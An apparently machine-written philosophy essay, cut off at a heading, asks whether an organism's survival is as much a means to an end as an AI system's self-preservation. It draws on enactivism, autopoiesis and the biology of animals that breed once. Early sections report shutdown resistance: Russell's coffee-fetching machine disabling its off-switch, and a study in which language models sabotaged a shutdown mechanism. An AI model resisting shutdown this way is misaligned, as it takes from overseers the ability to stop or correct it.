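# Organism self-maintenance as a means to gene replication, and the parity argument for AI

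## What the parity argument says

Living things work to stay alive, and some artificial intelligence (AI) systems act to keep themselves running. According to the parity argument, an organism's survival looks as much like a means to an end as an AI system's does, because natural selection shaped organisms to survive only so far as survival helped their genes to replicate. The argument is a reply to some philosophers and cognitive scientists who hold that the two cases differ in kind. In their view, an organism's effort to survive is its own, whereas an AI system protects itself only to serve a goal that people gave it.

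A Pacific salmon spends years at sea feeding, growing and escaping predators. Then it swims up a river and spawns once, after which its body breaks down and it dies. Cannon's *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* quotes at length a 2019 passage in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a comparable machine, whose task is to fetch coffee. If the machine is intelligent enough, it will work out that it fails at the task if someone switches it off first, so disabling the off-switch becomes a subgoal. Nobody has to program in a wish to live because, as Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Once the coffee has arrived, the machine has no more reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, much as the salmon's body stops repairing itself after spawning.

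Real systems sometimes behave a little like this. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) found that several leading language models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributed one model's resistance to a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal.

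### The terms of the dispute

Self-maintenance is the activity by which a system keeps producing and repairing the parts and conditions it depends on. Cells do this constantly. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) describes them as "fluid machines" that, as part of their operation, replace their own decaying components. Such a system is also precarious, meaning that its parts and processes would run down if its own activity stopped. A laptop is not precarious in this sense. It remains a laptop after a year in a drawer, whereas a salmon begins to decompose within a day if its metabolism stops.

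These two ideas are central to enactivism, the view that mind and meaning arise from the activity of living, self-maintaining bodies in their surroundings. The other side of the dispute takes its vocabulary from the biologist Richard Dawkins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), Dawkins defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". Genes are the main example. A vehicle, such as the salmon, is produced by replicators and helps them multiply by dealing with the environment. Dawkins argued that the salmon cannot also be a replicator, because sexual reproduction breaks up its genetic make-up in every generation and because it cannot pass on changes in its own structure, such as a scar. Genes last, but only as lines of copies, since no single stretch of DNA survives for long. Dawkins concluded that adaptations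 are always for the good of replicators, not vehicles.

This section relies on two distinctions that people on both sides tend to conflate. An activity is constitutive of a thing when it is part of what makes the thing what it is, and instrumental when it serves a further end. Moving the pieces according to the rules is constitutive of playing chess, while taking the train to the tournament is instrumental. Enactivists regard self-maintenance as constitutive of living things. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* describes a cell's activity as "coincident with, and not detached from, its very being". *Conscious enactive computation* (2018) reports a related distinction by Froese and Ziemke, who grant that a dishwasher on a timer has behavioural autonomy, since it controls its own operation, but deny that it has the constitutive autonomy of living systems. Running the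 wash cycle does nothing to keep the dishwasher in existence.

The other distinction is between intrinsic purposes, which a system has by its own nature, and derived purposes, which it has only through the purposes of a designer, a user or some other source. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) illustrates the difference with an oak, which grows, feeds itself and reproduces by nature, and a bed, whose function comes from outside it. The paper groups the objectives of AI systems with the function of the bed.

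An activity can be a means to something else and still serve the agent's own purpose, as when a runner eats a large breakfast in order to race. An activity can also be both constitutive and instrumental. Staying afloat is part of being a working ship, and the owner keeps the ship afloat to carry freight. Similarly, an organism's self-maintenance could be part of what the organism is and also exist because it helped genes to replicate. Much of the disagreement comes from assuming that these cannot both be true.

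### The premises and where they come from

No published work appears to state the whole parity argument. The version below is a reconstruction from parts found in evolutionary biology and in the philosophical debate over whether the purposes and meanings of minds and machines are derived.

1. An AI system's survival is not a concern of its own, enactivists hold, because it serves a further goal.
2. An organism's self-maintenance exists because it served the replication of genes, and organisms give it up where it no longer does.
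3. Whatever disqualifies the AI system's survival disqualifies the organism's as well.
4. So the contrast between them fails.

The clearest source for premise 1 is Bekkers and Ciaunica's *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), which argues that it is permissible to unplug an AI that begs for its continued existence. They write that an organism's drive to survive is an inherent property of its self-producing, metabolic existence, whereas an AI's drive, even one that emerged in training without anyone intending it, is "a goal ultimately imposed on the system", a calculation about survival. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, calls this condition "allotelic", meaning that an AI can at best form goals subordinate to the one a user supplies.

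The idea that a machine's survival is a means to its other goals comes from AI safety research. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) traces it to Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that any efficient goal-directed system will tend to acquire certain subgoals whatever its main goal is, and to Nick Bostrom's later restatement. Self-preservation is one of these subgoals because it is useful for nearly every other goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the same reason for expecting self-preservation in future agents. This is a prediction about behaviour, so it hardly matters to the argument whether the concern for survival is the machine's own. A machine that guards its off-switch only so that it can fetch coffee is just as hard to stop as one that values its survival for its own sake. The safety argument does not include the further claim that a mere means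 cannot be a concern of one's own.

Premise 2 draws on ordinary evolutionary biology. In the 1982 paper *Replicators and Vehicles*, Dawkins wrote that "all adaptations are for the preservation of DNA". The philosopher Daniel Dennett applied Dawkins's description of living bodies as survival machines for their genes to human minds. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) was surprised that philosophers had dismissed the suggestion as too radical, when the biology behind it was "not even controversial". He allowed that people dispute how important the fact is, which is a large concession because the parity argument needs the fact to be important. The examples of the salmon, the sterile worker bee and the ant that dies defending its nest are meant to show that organisms give up survival when something else serves replication better.

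"Served" must have a fairly strong meaning here. McGinn's *The Selfless Machine* extends Dawkins's picture by arguing that natural selection could not continue without genes, so genes, and ultimately we, are survival machines for natural selection. This argument relies on dependence alone. Selection kept the genes that built good bodies because those bodies spread the genes, but genes were never selected for keeping natural selection going. If dependence were enough to make one thing a means to another, nearly everything in biology would be a means to whatever depends on it, and premise 2 would be true but uninformative about purpose.

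Premise 3 has the least published support, and the argument depends on it most. It most resembles Dennett's argument that human purposes derive from genes in the way a machine's derive from its makers. But the coffee machine's goal traces back to a person who wants coffee, while the salmon's survival traces back to DNA, and Dawkins called the question of what DNA is for "the forbidden question", since DNA "just is". A defender of the organism can reply that genes therefore have no purposes, so an organism's purposes cannot derive from them. A defender of parity can answer that in both cases an activity is present because of its effect on something else and stops when the effect does, and that it makes no difference whether anybody wants the effect.

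### Where each side attacks

Enactivists can deny that premise 1 gives their real reason for disqualifying the AI system. They can say it is disqualified because it does not produce or maintain itself, whether or not its survival serves a further goal. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that ChatGPT depends on human intervention for its existence and upkeep and operates without precariousness. Heylighen observes that if the electricity failed, an AI would stop without trying to restore the supply. If the lack of self-maintenance is what disqualifies the AI, premise 3 cannot extend the disqualification to the salmon, which until it spawns is as precarious and as busy maintaining itself as any other animal. Bekkers and Ciaunica give both reasons. The parity argument threatens their claim that the AI's goal comes from outside, but not their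 claim that the hardware does not die when the power goes off.

This is probably the enactivists' best reply, but engineers can try to build precariousness into an artefact. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) defines a precarious artefact as one that regulates the conditions of its own continued organisation, integrity or capacity. Those conditions must be able to fail, depend partly on what the artefact does, and shape its later behaviour as they change. Some existing "homeostatic agents", which keep internal variables within bounds, already meet this definition. Enactivists may well say that the definition is too weak, but they would then need to explain what a stronger one would require.

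Another objection concerns premise 2. *Naturalizing relevance realization* describes an organism as its own final cause, in that its present organisation presupposes its future states and the process that keeps it going is driven from within. On this view, gene replication explains how salmon came to exist, but the fish's own end is to go on existing. This is hard to square with the fact that dying is a regular part of how salmon live. In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025) agrees that present AI systems cannot care about anything because they are not alive, but doubts that the essence of agency is a drive for self-preservation "come what may", at least on a narrow notion of the self. On a wider notion, the dying salmon is no longer a counterexample, but it is also less clear what is left of the claim that survival is the organism's own purpose.

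Heylighen is the most instructive opponent of premise 3 because he accepts the evolutionary history in full. In his example, an animal spits out a bitter berry because its sense of taste stands in for natural selection, rejecting the poison before it can kill the animal. He describes an organism's instinctive values as an internal representation of the demands of fitness. He compares this to the way a utility function, the formal measure of value that an AI system might maximise, stands in for the goal its designers wanted. He therefore accepts most of the parity argument, but he rejects its conclusion on the ground that evolution turned an outside pressure into an inner drive. It is unclear why training could not do the same, since he also describes reinforcement learning, in which feedback strengthens successful responses, as a more efficient form of the trial and error that underlies evolution.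 Elsewhere in the paper he gives a better answer, which is that AI systems are under pressure to be useful to people, whereas organisms were under pressure to survive and reproduce unaided. This answer depends on what the process selected for, so it would not apply to any AI system that people trained to keep itself going.

Boudry, who is not an enactivist, also draws the contrast in *What Does AI Want?*, but bases it on evolution. Boudry argues that evolved creatures have "non-negotiable, context-invariant drives" and a deep impulse towards self-preservation, while the goals of digital systems are narrow and depend on context. Proponents of the parity argument therefore cannot accuse Boudry of forgetting natural selection. The salmon is still a problem for the phrase "context-invariant", because its upkeep of its own body depends heavily on context.

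Those who think an AI system might have a stake in its own survival instead challenge the principle in premise 1 that a thing which serves a further end cannot be a concern of one's own. The example of the runner's breakfast suggests that this principle is too strong.

### Levelling down and levelling up

If the contrast fails, two opposite conclusions are possible. One is that neither organisms nor AI systems have a survival concern of their own (levelling down). The other is that an AI system can have one as much as an organism can (levelling up).

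Which of them is right depends on the principle that serving a further end disqualifies survival as a concern. If the principle is true, premise 2 rules out the organism's claim along with the machine's, and the result is levelling down. If it is false, this objection to the AI system fails, but that doesn't show that any AI system has a survival concern. An enactivist could still affirm the organism's concern and deny the machine's for a different reason, such as the machine's lack of self-production. Levelling down therefore needs an argument for the principle, which the parity argument assumes only because its opponents hold it. Levelling up needs an argument against the principle and a positive account of what having a survival concern takes.

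Gene-centred biology can seem to favour levelling down. A survey of biological agency from the John Templeton Foundation (2023) says that, if behaviour is a by-product of competition among gene variants, there is "no compelling reason" to see agency as more than a collection of adaptive behaviours. It adds that treating agency as real need not threaten that biology, because doing so changes the question to how living things do what we see them do. In any case, levelling down is hard to believe. Most people will give up a principle if it implies that a drowning dog has no stake of its own in reaching the surface.

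*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) considers several possible sources of an AI system's purpose, including its designers' intentions and whatever counts as its equivalent of survival, but does not choose between them. Sims (2022) is more definite. *Self-Concern Across Scales* defines self-concern as a system's tendency to bring about states compatible with its continued self-maintenance, and suggests that engineers might give machines something like it by copying the organisation of living systems. The coffee machine would not qualify merely by guarding its switch, because it keeps the current on but does not produce or repair any of the parts the current runs through.

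## The enactivist case that survival is an organism's own purpose

Enactivists usually trace the idea that organisms have purposes of their own to Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgement* (1790). They combine Kant's description of organisms with a twentieth-century philosophy of metabolism and a theory of the living cell to argue that an organism, by its nature, has survival as its own purpose.

### Kant and Jonas

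Kant contrasted living things with watches. One wheel in a watch moves another but does not produce it, and a watch that loses a wheel cannot grow a new one. A tree grows its own leaves, and the leaves feed the tree, which dies if it keeps losing them. Kant called a thing like the tree a natural purpose, meaning that it is "both cause and effect of itself". Each part exists through the other parts and for their sake, so each is both a means and an end. Kant also held that a tree produces itself in one sense when it produces another tree, so his idea of a natural purpose included reproduction from the start.

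However, as Weber and Varela (2002) explain in *Life after Kant*, Kant held that human minds have to think of organisms as purposive because we cannot make sense of them through mechanical causes alone, and that we cannot know whether the purposes are really there. Many biologists have since treated talk of purpose as shorthand that a full causal account could replace. Weber and Varela want to keep Kant's description of the organism but drop his limit on what we can know, so they need a reason to think that the purpose is in the organism and not only in the observer's way of looking at it.

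They find part of that reason in the philosopher Hans Jonas, who started from metabolism. Unlike a stone, which lasts by keeping the same matter, an animal must keep exchanging its matter or it dies. Jonas concluded that a living form does not depend on any particular matter but always needs new matter. Organisms are therefore "things whose existence is their own achievement", and because they can fail at it, their continued existence is a concern for them in a way that a stone's is not.

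Jonas also argued from inner experience. He held that we know what it is to want to go on living, and that we recognise the same striving in other creatures, even in a bacterium swimming away from a harmful chemical. This argument is weaker than his argument from metabolism, which does not depend on it. Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward have objected that the argument from experience is anthropomorphic, and the bacterium would still swim away if it were a mechanism with no concern for anything.

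For Jonas, an organism maintains a particular form of activity. He did not claim that it aims to last as long as possible. He wrote that if permanence were what mattered, life should never have started, and that the right question is "duration of what?" A mayfly's short adult life is therefore not in itself a problem for his view.

### Autopoiesis and sense-making

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed a definition of living systems that mentions neither purposes nor genes. They called the defining property autopoiesis, or self-production. As Weber and Varela describe it, an autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce and destroy components, which in turn continuously regenerate the network and make the system a distinct unit in space. In a cell, metabolism makes the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the ingredients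 of metabolism from drifting away. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it produces cars rather than the factory itself.

Weber and Varela argue that two kinds of purpose come with this organisation. The organism acts to maintain its own identity, and its surroundings take on meaning according to how they affect that effort. In Varela's example, sucrose becomes food only when a bacterium swims towards it and uses it to maintain itself.

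They use the same reasoning against Dawkins's picture of bodies as machines that carry out and preserve a genetic program. A genome has effects only when a living body interprets it according to its current needs, so they see no reason to think the body exists to serve the program. They are right that DNA does nothing by itself, but this is a point about how development works, and someone who thinks that bodies exist because they spread genes can accept it.

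Autopoiesis fits single cells best. Weber and Varela deny that a multicellular body is an autopoietic unit, and say that it inherits its autonomy through its nervous system. That would be odd for an oak, which has no nervous system yet is an excellent example of Kant's natural purpose.

Ezequiel Di Paolo found another gap in 2005, in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*. A system either produces itself or it doesn't. A bacterium in water where the sugar is running out remains fully autopoietic until it dies, so the definition gives no sense in which its situation is getting worse. Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity, a system's capacity to detect that its state is moving towards the limits of what it can survive and to change course before it gets there. Many bacteria do this by turning in a new direction when they sense that food is becoming scarcer. Such regulation is necessary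 because living systems are precarious. A system whose parts lasted by themselves would have nothing to regulate for.

Evan Thompson's *Mind in Life* (2007) uses the term "sense-making" for the way an adaptive, self-producing system treats parts of its surroundings as attractive, repellent or indifferent depending on how they affect its survival. Thompson regards this as a minimal form of cognition. A thermostat responds to temperature but does not make sense of it in this way, because it continues to exist whether the room is warm or cold.

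### Closure of constraints

Circularity alone does not distinguish living things, because many lifeless processes are circular. Water evaporates from the sea, falls as rain, runs down a river and evaporates again. The philosopher Georg Toepfer calls even this cycle teleological, meaning directed at an end, but most defenders of biological purpose want to exclude it. *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* (Montévil and Mossio, 2015) gives a definition meant to exclude the water cycle, which starts from the difference between a process and a constraint.

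A process is any change in which something turns into something else. If A turns into B, then C is a constraint on that process at a timescale τ when two conditions hold:

1. A turns into B differently under the influence of C than it would without C.
2. The features of C that make this difference stay the same through the process, at timescale τ.

An enzyme, for example, greatly speeds up a chemical reaction and comes out of it unchanged. It does change briefly while bound to the reacting molecules, so τ has to cover the whole reaction. Over much longer periods enzymes decay, and the cell has to replace them.

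Because constraints must be replaced, they depend on other constraints. One constraint depends on another when the second acts on a process that produces the features the first needs to work. Enzymes, for example, depend on ribosomes, the structures that assemble proteins, because ribosomes build them and are not changed in the process.

Closure is a property of a whole set of constraints. Each member must depend directly on at least one other member, and at least one other must depend on it. "Directly" means, roughly, that no later step comes between the constraint's work and the finished product. The set must also not divide into two sets that are each closed, since it would then be two systems.

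A much simplified cell has three constraints:

| Constraint | What it does | What it helps to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Enzymes | Speed up the reactions that make membrane molecules | The membrane |
| Membrane | Holds building materials together while ribosomes assemble | Ribosomes |
| Ribosomes | Link amino acids into proteins | Enzymes |

If any one of them stops working for long enough, the cell loses the other two as well. A real cell has a vast number of constraints with many links between them, and nobody has a complete list for any organism. The cell still takes in food and depends on outside conditions it does nothing to produce, such as the temperature of its pond, so closure does not make it self-sufficient.

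The water cycle does not meet the definition. The slope of the ground sends the river downhill, but the cycle does not make the slope. Mossio and Bich (2014) acknowledge in *What makes biological organisation teleological* that rivers cut their own beds, but reply that the cycle would continue even if rivers did not. A heat engine fails for a similar reason. Its cylinder and piston direct the expansion of the gas, but the engine's work is not used to make cylinders and pistons.

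Mossio and Bich use closure to argue that organisms have goals. In the simplified cell, what ribosomes do can explain why they exist. They build enzymes, which make the membrane, and without the membrane there would soon be no ribosomes. This doesn't require backward causation, because existing ribosomes help to produce later ones. The same reasoning applies to the cell as a whole, whose activity helps to create the conditions in which it can exist. Mossio and Bich take those conditions to be the cell's goal. In living systems, they write, "their goal and their own existence are one and the same thing", whereas a knife's goal is to cut, which is different from continuing to exist.

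Self-maintenance is also a source of norms. According to Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, the heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping helps maintain the organism, which in turn maintains the heart. This account implies that a heart that stops pumping has failed, rather than merely changed its behaviour, because the organism must work in certain ways or cease to exist.

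Mossio and Bich write that the conditions of existence a system helps to bring about "can be interpreted as" its goal. This is a proposal about what a purpose in nature could be, not a deduction from the fact that the system helps to maintain itself. In its favor, the proposal explains why parts are there, separates working from failing, and covers oaks as well as bacteria. But someone who thinks that a purpose requires a mind, or a history of selection, could accept every biological detail and still decline to call anything in the cell a goal. Mossio and Bich answer the objection about selection by arguing that selection presupposes organisms that already keep themselves alive.

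### Why survival is supposed to be constitutive

A cell that stops producing itself ceases to exist. Its proteins decay, its membrane leaks, and what remains is a mixture of chemicals that needs nothing. Enactivists conclude that self-maintenance is part of being an organism, rather than a project that an existing organism adopts, as a person can take up running and later quit.

Some organisms come close to stopping without dying. Bich, in *Biological Organization*, treats bacterial spores as an extreme case, though their shutdown is only partial. Dried tardigrades, animals about half a millimetre long, are a harder case because they can revive after a period with no measurable metabolism. An enactivist could say that a dried tardigrade is still an organism because it keeps an organisation that it built and can resume. That seems reasonable, but it means that the tardigrade differs from a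 switched-off machine in how its parts came to exist, not in whether it can stop.

The enactivist argument may also prove too little. An organism has to be alive to pursue anything, but Russell's coffee machine also has to be running to fetch coffee, which is why people call its survival instrumental. If self-maintenance were only a precondition of having goals, the organism's survival would be instrumental too.

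The enactivist therefore needs the stronger claim that an organism's goals come from its self-maintenance. Sugar is good for a bacterium because of what it does for the bacterium's metabolism, but nothing about keeping a coffee machine running makes coffee good for the machine. The machine has a reason to survive because it has the goal of making coffee, whereas the bacterium's other goals come from its need to maintain itself. This is probably the best way to state the contrast, but it concerns the order of explanation within a single organism's life and does not explain how such organisms came to exist.

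### The contrast with AI

Jaeger (2023) applies this line of thought to AI in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*. Jaeger argues that the primary goal of any organism is to continue existing, and "nobody told it to do so", whereas an algorithm always acts on behalf of a person or an organisation that supplies its instructions, objectives and data. Jaeger includes large language models because their training, though indirect, still serves a task that people chose, such as completing text.

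He also contrasts cells with computers. Engineers separate software from hardware as far as they can, so that the same program can run on many machines. A cell has no such separation, because its genetic instructions help to make the molecules that carry them out.

The vocabulary of constraints makes this more exact. A computer chip is a constraint in Montévil and Mossio's sense, since it directs the flow of current and is unchanged by each calculation. But the chip does not depend on the calculation. A factory made it, and a technician replaces it when it fails. However complicated the calculation is, it does not maintain the chip that directs it, and when it stops, the chip and the stored program stay as they were. A data centre needs electricity much as an animal needs food, so reliance on an outside supply is not the difference.

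Jaeger's point about outside goals has the same weakness as Bekkers and Ciaunica's. An organism did not choose survival as its goal either, and an AI system might come to protect itself without anyone telling it to. The point about construction is safer because, if the chip doesn't need the program, it doesn't matter where the goal came from.

In a footnote, Jaeger concedes that some organisms sacrifice themselves. He explains most such cases by inclusive fitness, which counts an organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction as well as its own offspring. This is correct, but the parity argument relies on the same biology. Jaeger does not explain how survival can be the primary goal of an animal that sacrifices itself for its relatives.

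Jaeger also predicted that algorithms would remain unable to handle ambiguous or ill-defined problems. AI systems have made a good deal of progress on such problems since 2023, so that prediction looks poor. The argument about purpose does not depend on it, because a machine could be better than any person at every task and still do nothing to produce its own parts.

### Purpose and consciousness

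Some of the best-known recent arguments against AI that appeal to life are about consciousness. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He draws on much of the same material, including Jonas and the contrast between cells, which produce themselves, and computers, which produce something else.

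Seth holds that the brain perceives by predicting its sensory signals and correcting the predictions when they are wrong. Some of these predictions concern the inside of the body, and they serve more to keep things such as blood pressure within safe limits than to find out what is there. Seth thinks this is why emotions feel good or bad. Even single cells, including neurons, work to stay alive, so there is no clear point where the living process ends and mere hardware begins. If this is right, a machine might have to be alive in some sense to be conscious. Seth does not claim to have shown that a conscious machine is impossible, or that life has to be carbon-based.

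Mossio and Bich's account of goals does not mention experience, so it does not depend on Seth being right about any of this. Jaeger likewise attributes agency to bacteria and holds that agency requires no cognition or intention. In *Mind in Life*, Thompson thought that bacteria make sense of their surroundings but saw no good reason to think they are conscious. Weber and Varela are less careful, and move quickly from self-production to the claim that life is "always subjective in the strong sense".

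Bekkers and Ciaunica's 2026 paper on unplugging an AI that begs to continue also combines the two questions of whether the machine feels anything and whether its drive to survive is its own. A yeast cell maintains itself but presumably feels nothing. On some theories of consciousness, a computer program could feel something without maintaining itself. The parity argument is about purpose, so evidence that AI systems lack consciousness would not refute it.

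### Dissent within the tradition

Maturana, who helped develop the concept of autopoiesis, denied that living systems have purposes, and in the early 1970s Varela agreed with him. Mossio and Bich report that the two men accepted talk of goals and functions as an aid to research but not as explanation. They objected to treating the genome as the one part that controls the organism, and to explaining a present organism by events on an evolutionary timescale.

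Maturana also had a more general reason, which he continued to hold. A cell's behavior at any moment depends on its structure and on what is acting on it at that moment. An observer who watches for longer can see that the cell's changes tend to keep it alive, and may say that it acted in order to survive. For Maturana, this describes the observer's comparison of earlier and later states, not anything at work in the cell. On his view, organisms have no more purpose of their own than machines do, and his argument does not depend on genes.

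Varela's paper with Weber defends the purposes he had earlier rejected. The definition of autopoiesis was essentially the same in both periods, which suggests that the definition alone does not settle whether organisms have purposes. Mossio and Bich object that giving up purposes altogether can hide the differences between organisms and other systems. But Maturana could mark the difference by saying that organisms produce themselves and rivers don't. He could not easily say that a diseased heart is failing, except as a remark about what observers expect of hearts.

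Other critics doubt that self-preservation can supply norms. A candle flame keeps the temperature high enough for combustion, vaporises the wax and draws in oxygen, so it helps to maintain the conditions for its own existence. In 2009, Mossio and colleagues accepted that a flame has closure, and they held that closure grounds goals and norms. They denied only that the flame's parts have functions, because it does not produce distinct parts that do different jobs. It seems to follow that a flame has the goal of burning and is doing badly when it flickers. The later definition is more demanding because it requires a network of mutually dependent constraints, but Mossio and Bich still describe the status of simple self-maintaining systems as controversial.

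The philosopher Miguel García-Valdecasas similarly objects that autocatalysis, in which the products of a chemical reaction speed up that same reaction, meets the defining features of autopoiesis without being directed at any end. He also argues that neither closure nor autonomy is enough to specify the norms an organism is supposed to follow.

Part of the difficulty is the word "must". A bacterium must take in food to continue existing, and an ice cube must stay cold, but nobody thinks a melting ice cube has failed at anything. The usual reply is that the ice cube does nothing to keep itself cold. That is true, but a flame does something to keep itself hot. So working to maintain itself may be necessary for a system to have norms without being sufficient.

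Bich (2024), in *Organisational teleology 2.0*, criticises the account he and Mossio proposed. Closure covers how an organism makes and replaces its parts but leaves out much of what it does to adjust to its circumstances. Di Paolo had found a similar gap in autopoiesis almost twenty years earlier. Bich responds by basing purpose on regulatory control, which is an organism's capacity to adjust its own activities in ways that keep it going.

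An example in *Biological Organization* shows what this adds. The bacterium *Synechococcus* gets energy from photosynthesis, which releases oxygen, and it also fixes nitrogen with an enzyme that oxygen poisons. It uses an internal clock to photosynthesize by day and fix nitrogen by night. Switching at the wrong time would be a mistake in a fairly clear sense, and a flame cannot make a comparable one.

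Regulation makes it easier to see how an organism could pursue survival well or badly, but it does not show that survival is the standard for judging everything the organism regulates. Organisms also regulate their growth and reproduction, and some do so in ways that destroy their own bodies.

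## Animals that reproduce once and die

Pacific salmon, many octopuses and the males of a few small marsupials breed once and then die, which biologists call semelparity. It is unusual among animals. In *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals*, Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez (2026) found reports of it in about 5,000 of the roughly one million named animal species. In the parity argument, these animals are evidence that survival is a means to replication. Evolutionary theory explains why selection would favour semelparity, and experiments on several species show that the animals could have lived much longer.

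### The gene's-eye view and the disposable soma

The gene's-eye view, which Dawkins popularised in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), is a way of working out which inherited traits will spread. Suppose a population of fish has two versions of a gene. One version makes fish repair their tissues thoroughly, while the other makes them put some of the material for repair into eggs and die younger. The version that leaves more copies will become more common, and a fish's lifespan matters only insofar as it affects the number of copies.

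A type of fish that dies early and leaves many young will outcompete a type that lives long and leaves few, even if selection acts on whole bodies and not directly on genes, as the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued.

George Williams had used similar reasoning in 1957 to explain ageing. According to *Reproductive Suicide* (Gems, Kern and colleagues, 2021), his idea was that selection can favour a gene variant that helps an animal early in life even if it causes disease later. Biologists call this antagonistic pleiotropy.

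In 1977 Thomas Kirkwood applied the idea of a trade-off to repair. His disposable soma theory distinguishes the germ line, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, from the soma, the rest of the body. Cells make errors when they copy DNA and build proteins, and preventing those errors takes energy. Selection strongly favours accuracy in the germ line because an error there can pass to every later generation, whereas an error in a liver cell disappears when the animal dies. *A unified framework for evolutionary genetic and physiological theories of aging* quotes Kirkwood's suggestion that enough accuracy to keep the whole body from ageing might be "a luxury our genes do better to forego".

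If cold and predators kill nine out of ten mice every year, whatever their condition, only one mouse in a hundred will reach its third year. A gene that keeps mice healthy in that year by diverting energy from their first litter will leave all hundred with fewer young and benefit only one, so selection will usually remove it. The best level of repair is therefore too low to prevent damage from building up. *The hyperfunction theory* attributes this conclusion to Kirkwood's line of reasoning.

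Kirkwood's theory is less secure as an account of how bodies age. *Biological constraint, evolutionary spandrels and antagonistic pleiotropy* describes the empirical support as limited, with some evidence against it, and questions whether accumulated damage is the main cause of conditions such as heart disease. The theory also fits salmon badly, because their bodies do not slowly wear out for lack of repair. Gems and colleagues point out that animals like these actively break down some of their own organs and use the material for reproduction. Kirkwood's more general claim, that selection involves a trade-off between the body's survival and offspring, does carry over.

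### What a parent's survival is worth

A short calculation shows how many offspring make up for a parent's death. Count only females, and assume that a female who survives her first year breeds at the end of it. Let *c* be the chance that a newborn survives to breed, and *p* the chance that an adult survives from one breeding season to the next. Females that breed once and die have *B*ₐ daughters each, and females that breed every year have *B*ₚ daughters each time.

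If 100 females breed once and die, next year's breeders are their surviving daughters, so there are 100 × *cB*ₐ of them. The population multiplies each year by

*cB*ₐ.

Among repeat breeders, some of the mothers also survive, so the population multiplies by

*cB*ₚ + *p*.

The two ways of life do equally well when *cB*ₐ = *cB*ₚ + *p*. Dividing by *c* gives

*B*ₐ = *B*ₚ + *p*/*c*.

A newborn female has probability *c* of being in next year's breeding population, and her mother has probability *p*, so the mother is worth *p*/*c* newborns. A female that dies after breeding must therefore produce *p*/*c* more daughters to match one that saves resources to survive and breed again.

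| Newborn survival (*c*) | Adult survival (*p*) | Extra daughters needed to make up for dying (*p*/*c*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 |

The top row shows the case that the ecologist Lamont Cole considered in 1954, in which organisms die only from breeding. Hughes (2017), in *Between semelparity and iteroparity*, quotes Cole's conclusion that for an annual species the gain from becoming perennial would be "exactly equivalent to adding one individual to the average litter size". Producing one more egg seems much easier than surviving another year, so most species should breed once and die, but most do not. This contradiction became known as Cole's paradox.

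Charnov and Schaffer (1973), in *Life history consequences of natural selection*, resolved the paradox by allowing adults and young to survive at different rates. Most young animals die before they can breed, while adults have already survived the most dangerous part of their lives. If one newborn in a hundred survives and half the adults do, a female that dies after breeding needs 50 extra daughters to make up for her own death. But if only one adult in fifty would survive anyway, two extra daughters are enough, and selection can favour a female that uses up her body to produce them.

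The calculation assumes that every year is alike. In a year when all the young die, *c* is zero, and a population of females that breed once and die disappears. Repeat breeders lose their young too, but the surviving adults can try again. A long adult life can thus insure against such years, as Garth Murphy argued in the 1960s. Later models that include crowding and movement between habitats give less clear-cut results.

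Biologists cannot test the formula by measuring *p* in a salmon, because *p* is the chance that the fish would survive if it held back, and no fish in the species still do. Instead, they compare related species. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez describe a study by Bernard Crespi and Rebecca Teo of 12 sea-going salmon and trout species and seven freshwater populations. The species that died after breeding had long, risky migrations and the largest bodies and eggs, while the freshwater fish that travelled short distances bred repeatedly. Holly Kindsvater and colleagues later examined 363 populations and found that breeding once had evolved where outside dangers were high or where producing large eggs greatly reduced a female's survival. This is roughly what the formula predicts, since a fish that is unlikely to complete the journey twice loses little by dying after the first.

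In the wolf spider *Geolycosa domifex*, *p* is extremely low. The mother has to open her sealed burrow to let her young out, and wasps then kill more than 99% of mothers. With *p* below 0.01, even if only one in a hundred newborns survived, a mother's future reproduction would be worth less than one extra daughter.

The strain of breeding does not by itself make an animal reproduce only once and die. The Antarctic sea star *Neosmilaster georgianus* uses up its energy stores during months of brooding and needs two years to recover, but adults usually survive those two years and breed again.

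Male antechinuses, mouse-like Australian marsupials, need a different explanation. They all die at about eleven and a half months, at the end of a single mating season. Females live in the same places, share nests with the males and can survive to breed in a second year, so there is no sign of an outside danger that would have killed the males anyway. The explanation seems to be how steeply a male's reproductive success rises with his effort.

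Suppose a male who puts all his effort into one season leaves one surviving son and dies, while a male who puts in half as much has a 0.4 chance of living to the next season. If half the effort brings 70% of the success, he contributes 0.7 sons plus 0.4 of himself, or 1.1 in all, and does better than the first male. If it brings only 25% of the success, because harder-working rivals displace his sperm, he contributes 0.65 and does worse, even though his chance of surviving is the same.

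Antechinus mating looks like a contest of this second sort. A single copulation can last 12 to 14 hours, and the dominant males, who win the most fertilisations, die fastest. Diana Fisher and colleagues compared 52 species of insect-eating marsupials and found that males were less likely to survive mating in species with larger testes and longer copulations, both signs of intense competition between sperm. But Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez know of no thorough test of this kind of model on animal data, so the shape of the curve remains an inference.

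### Keeping the animals alive

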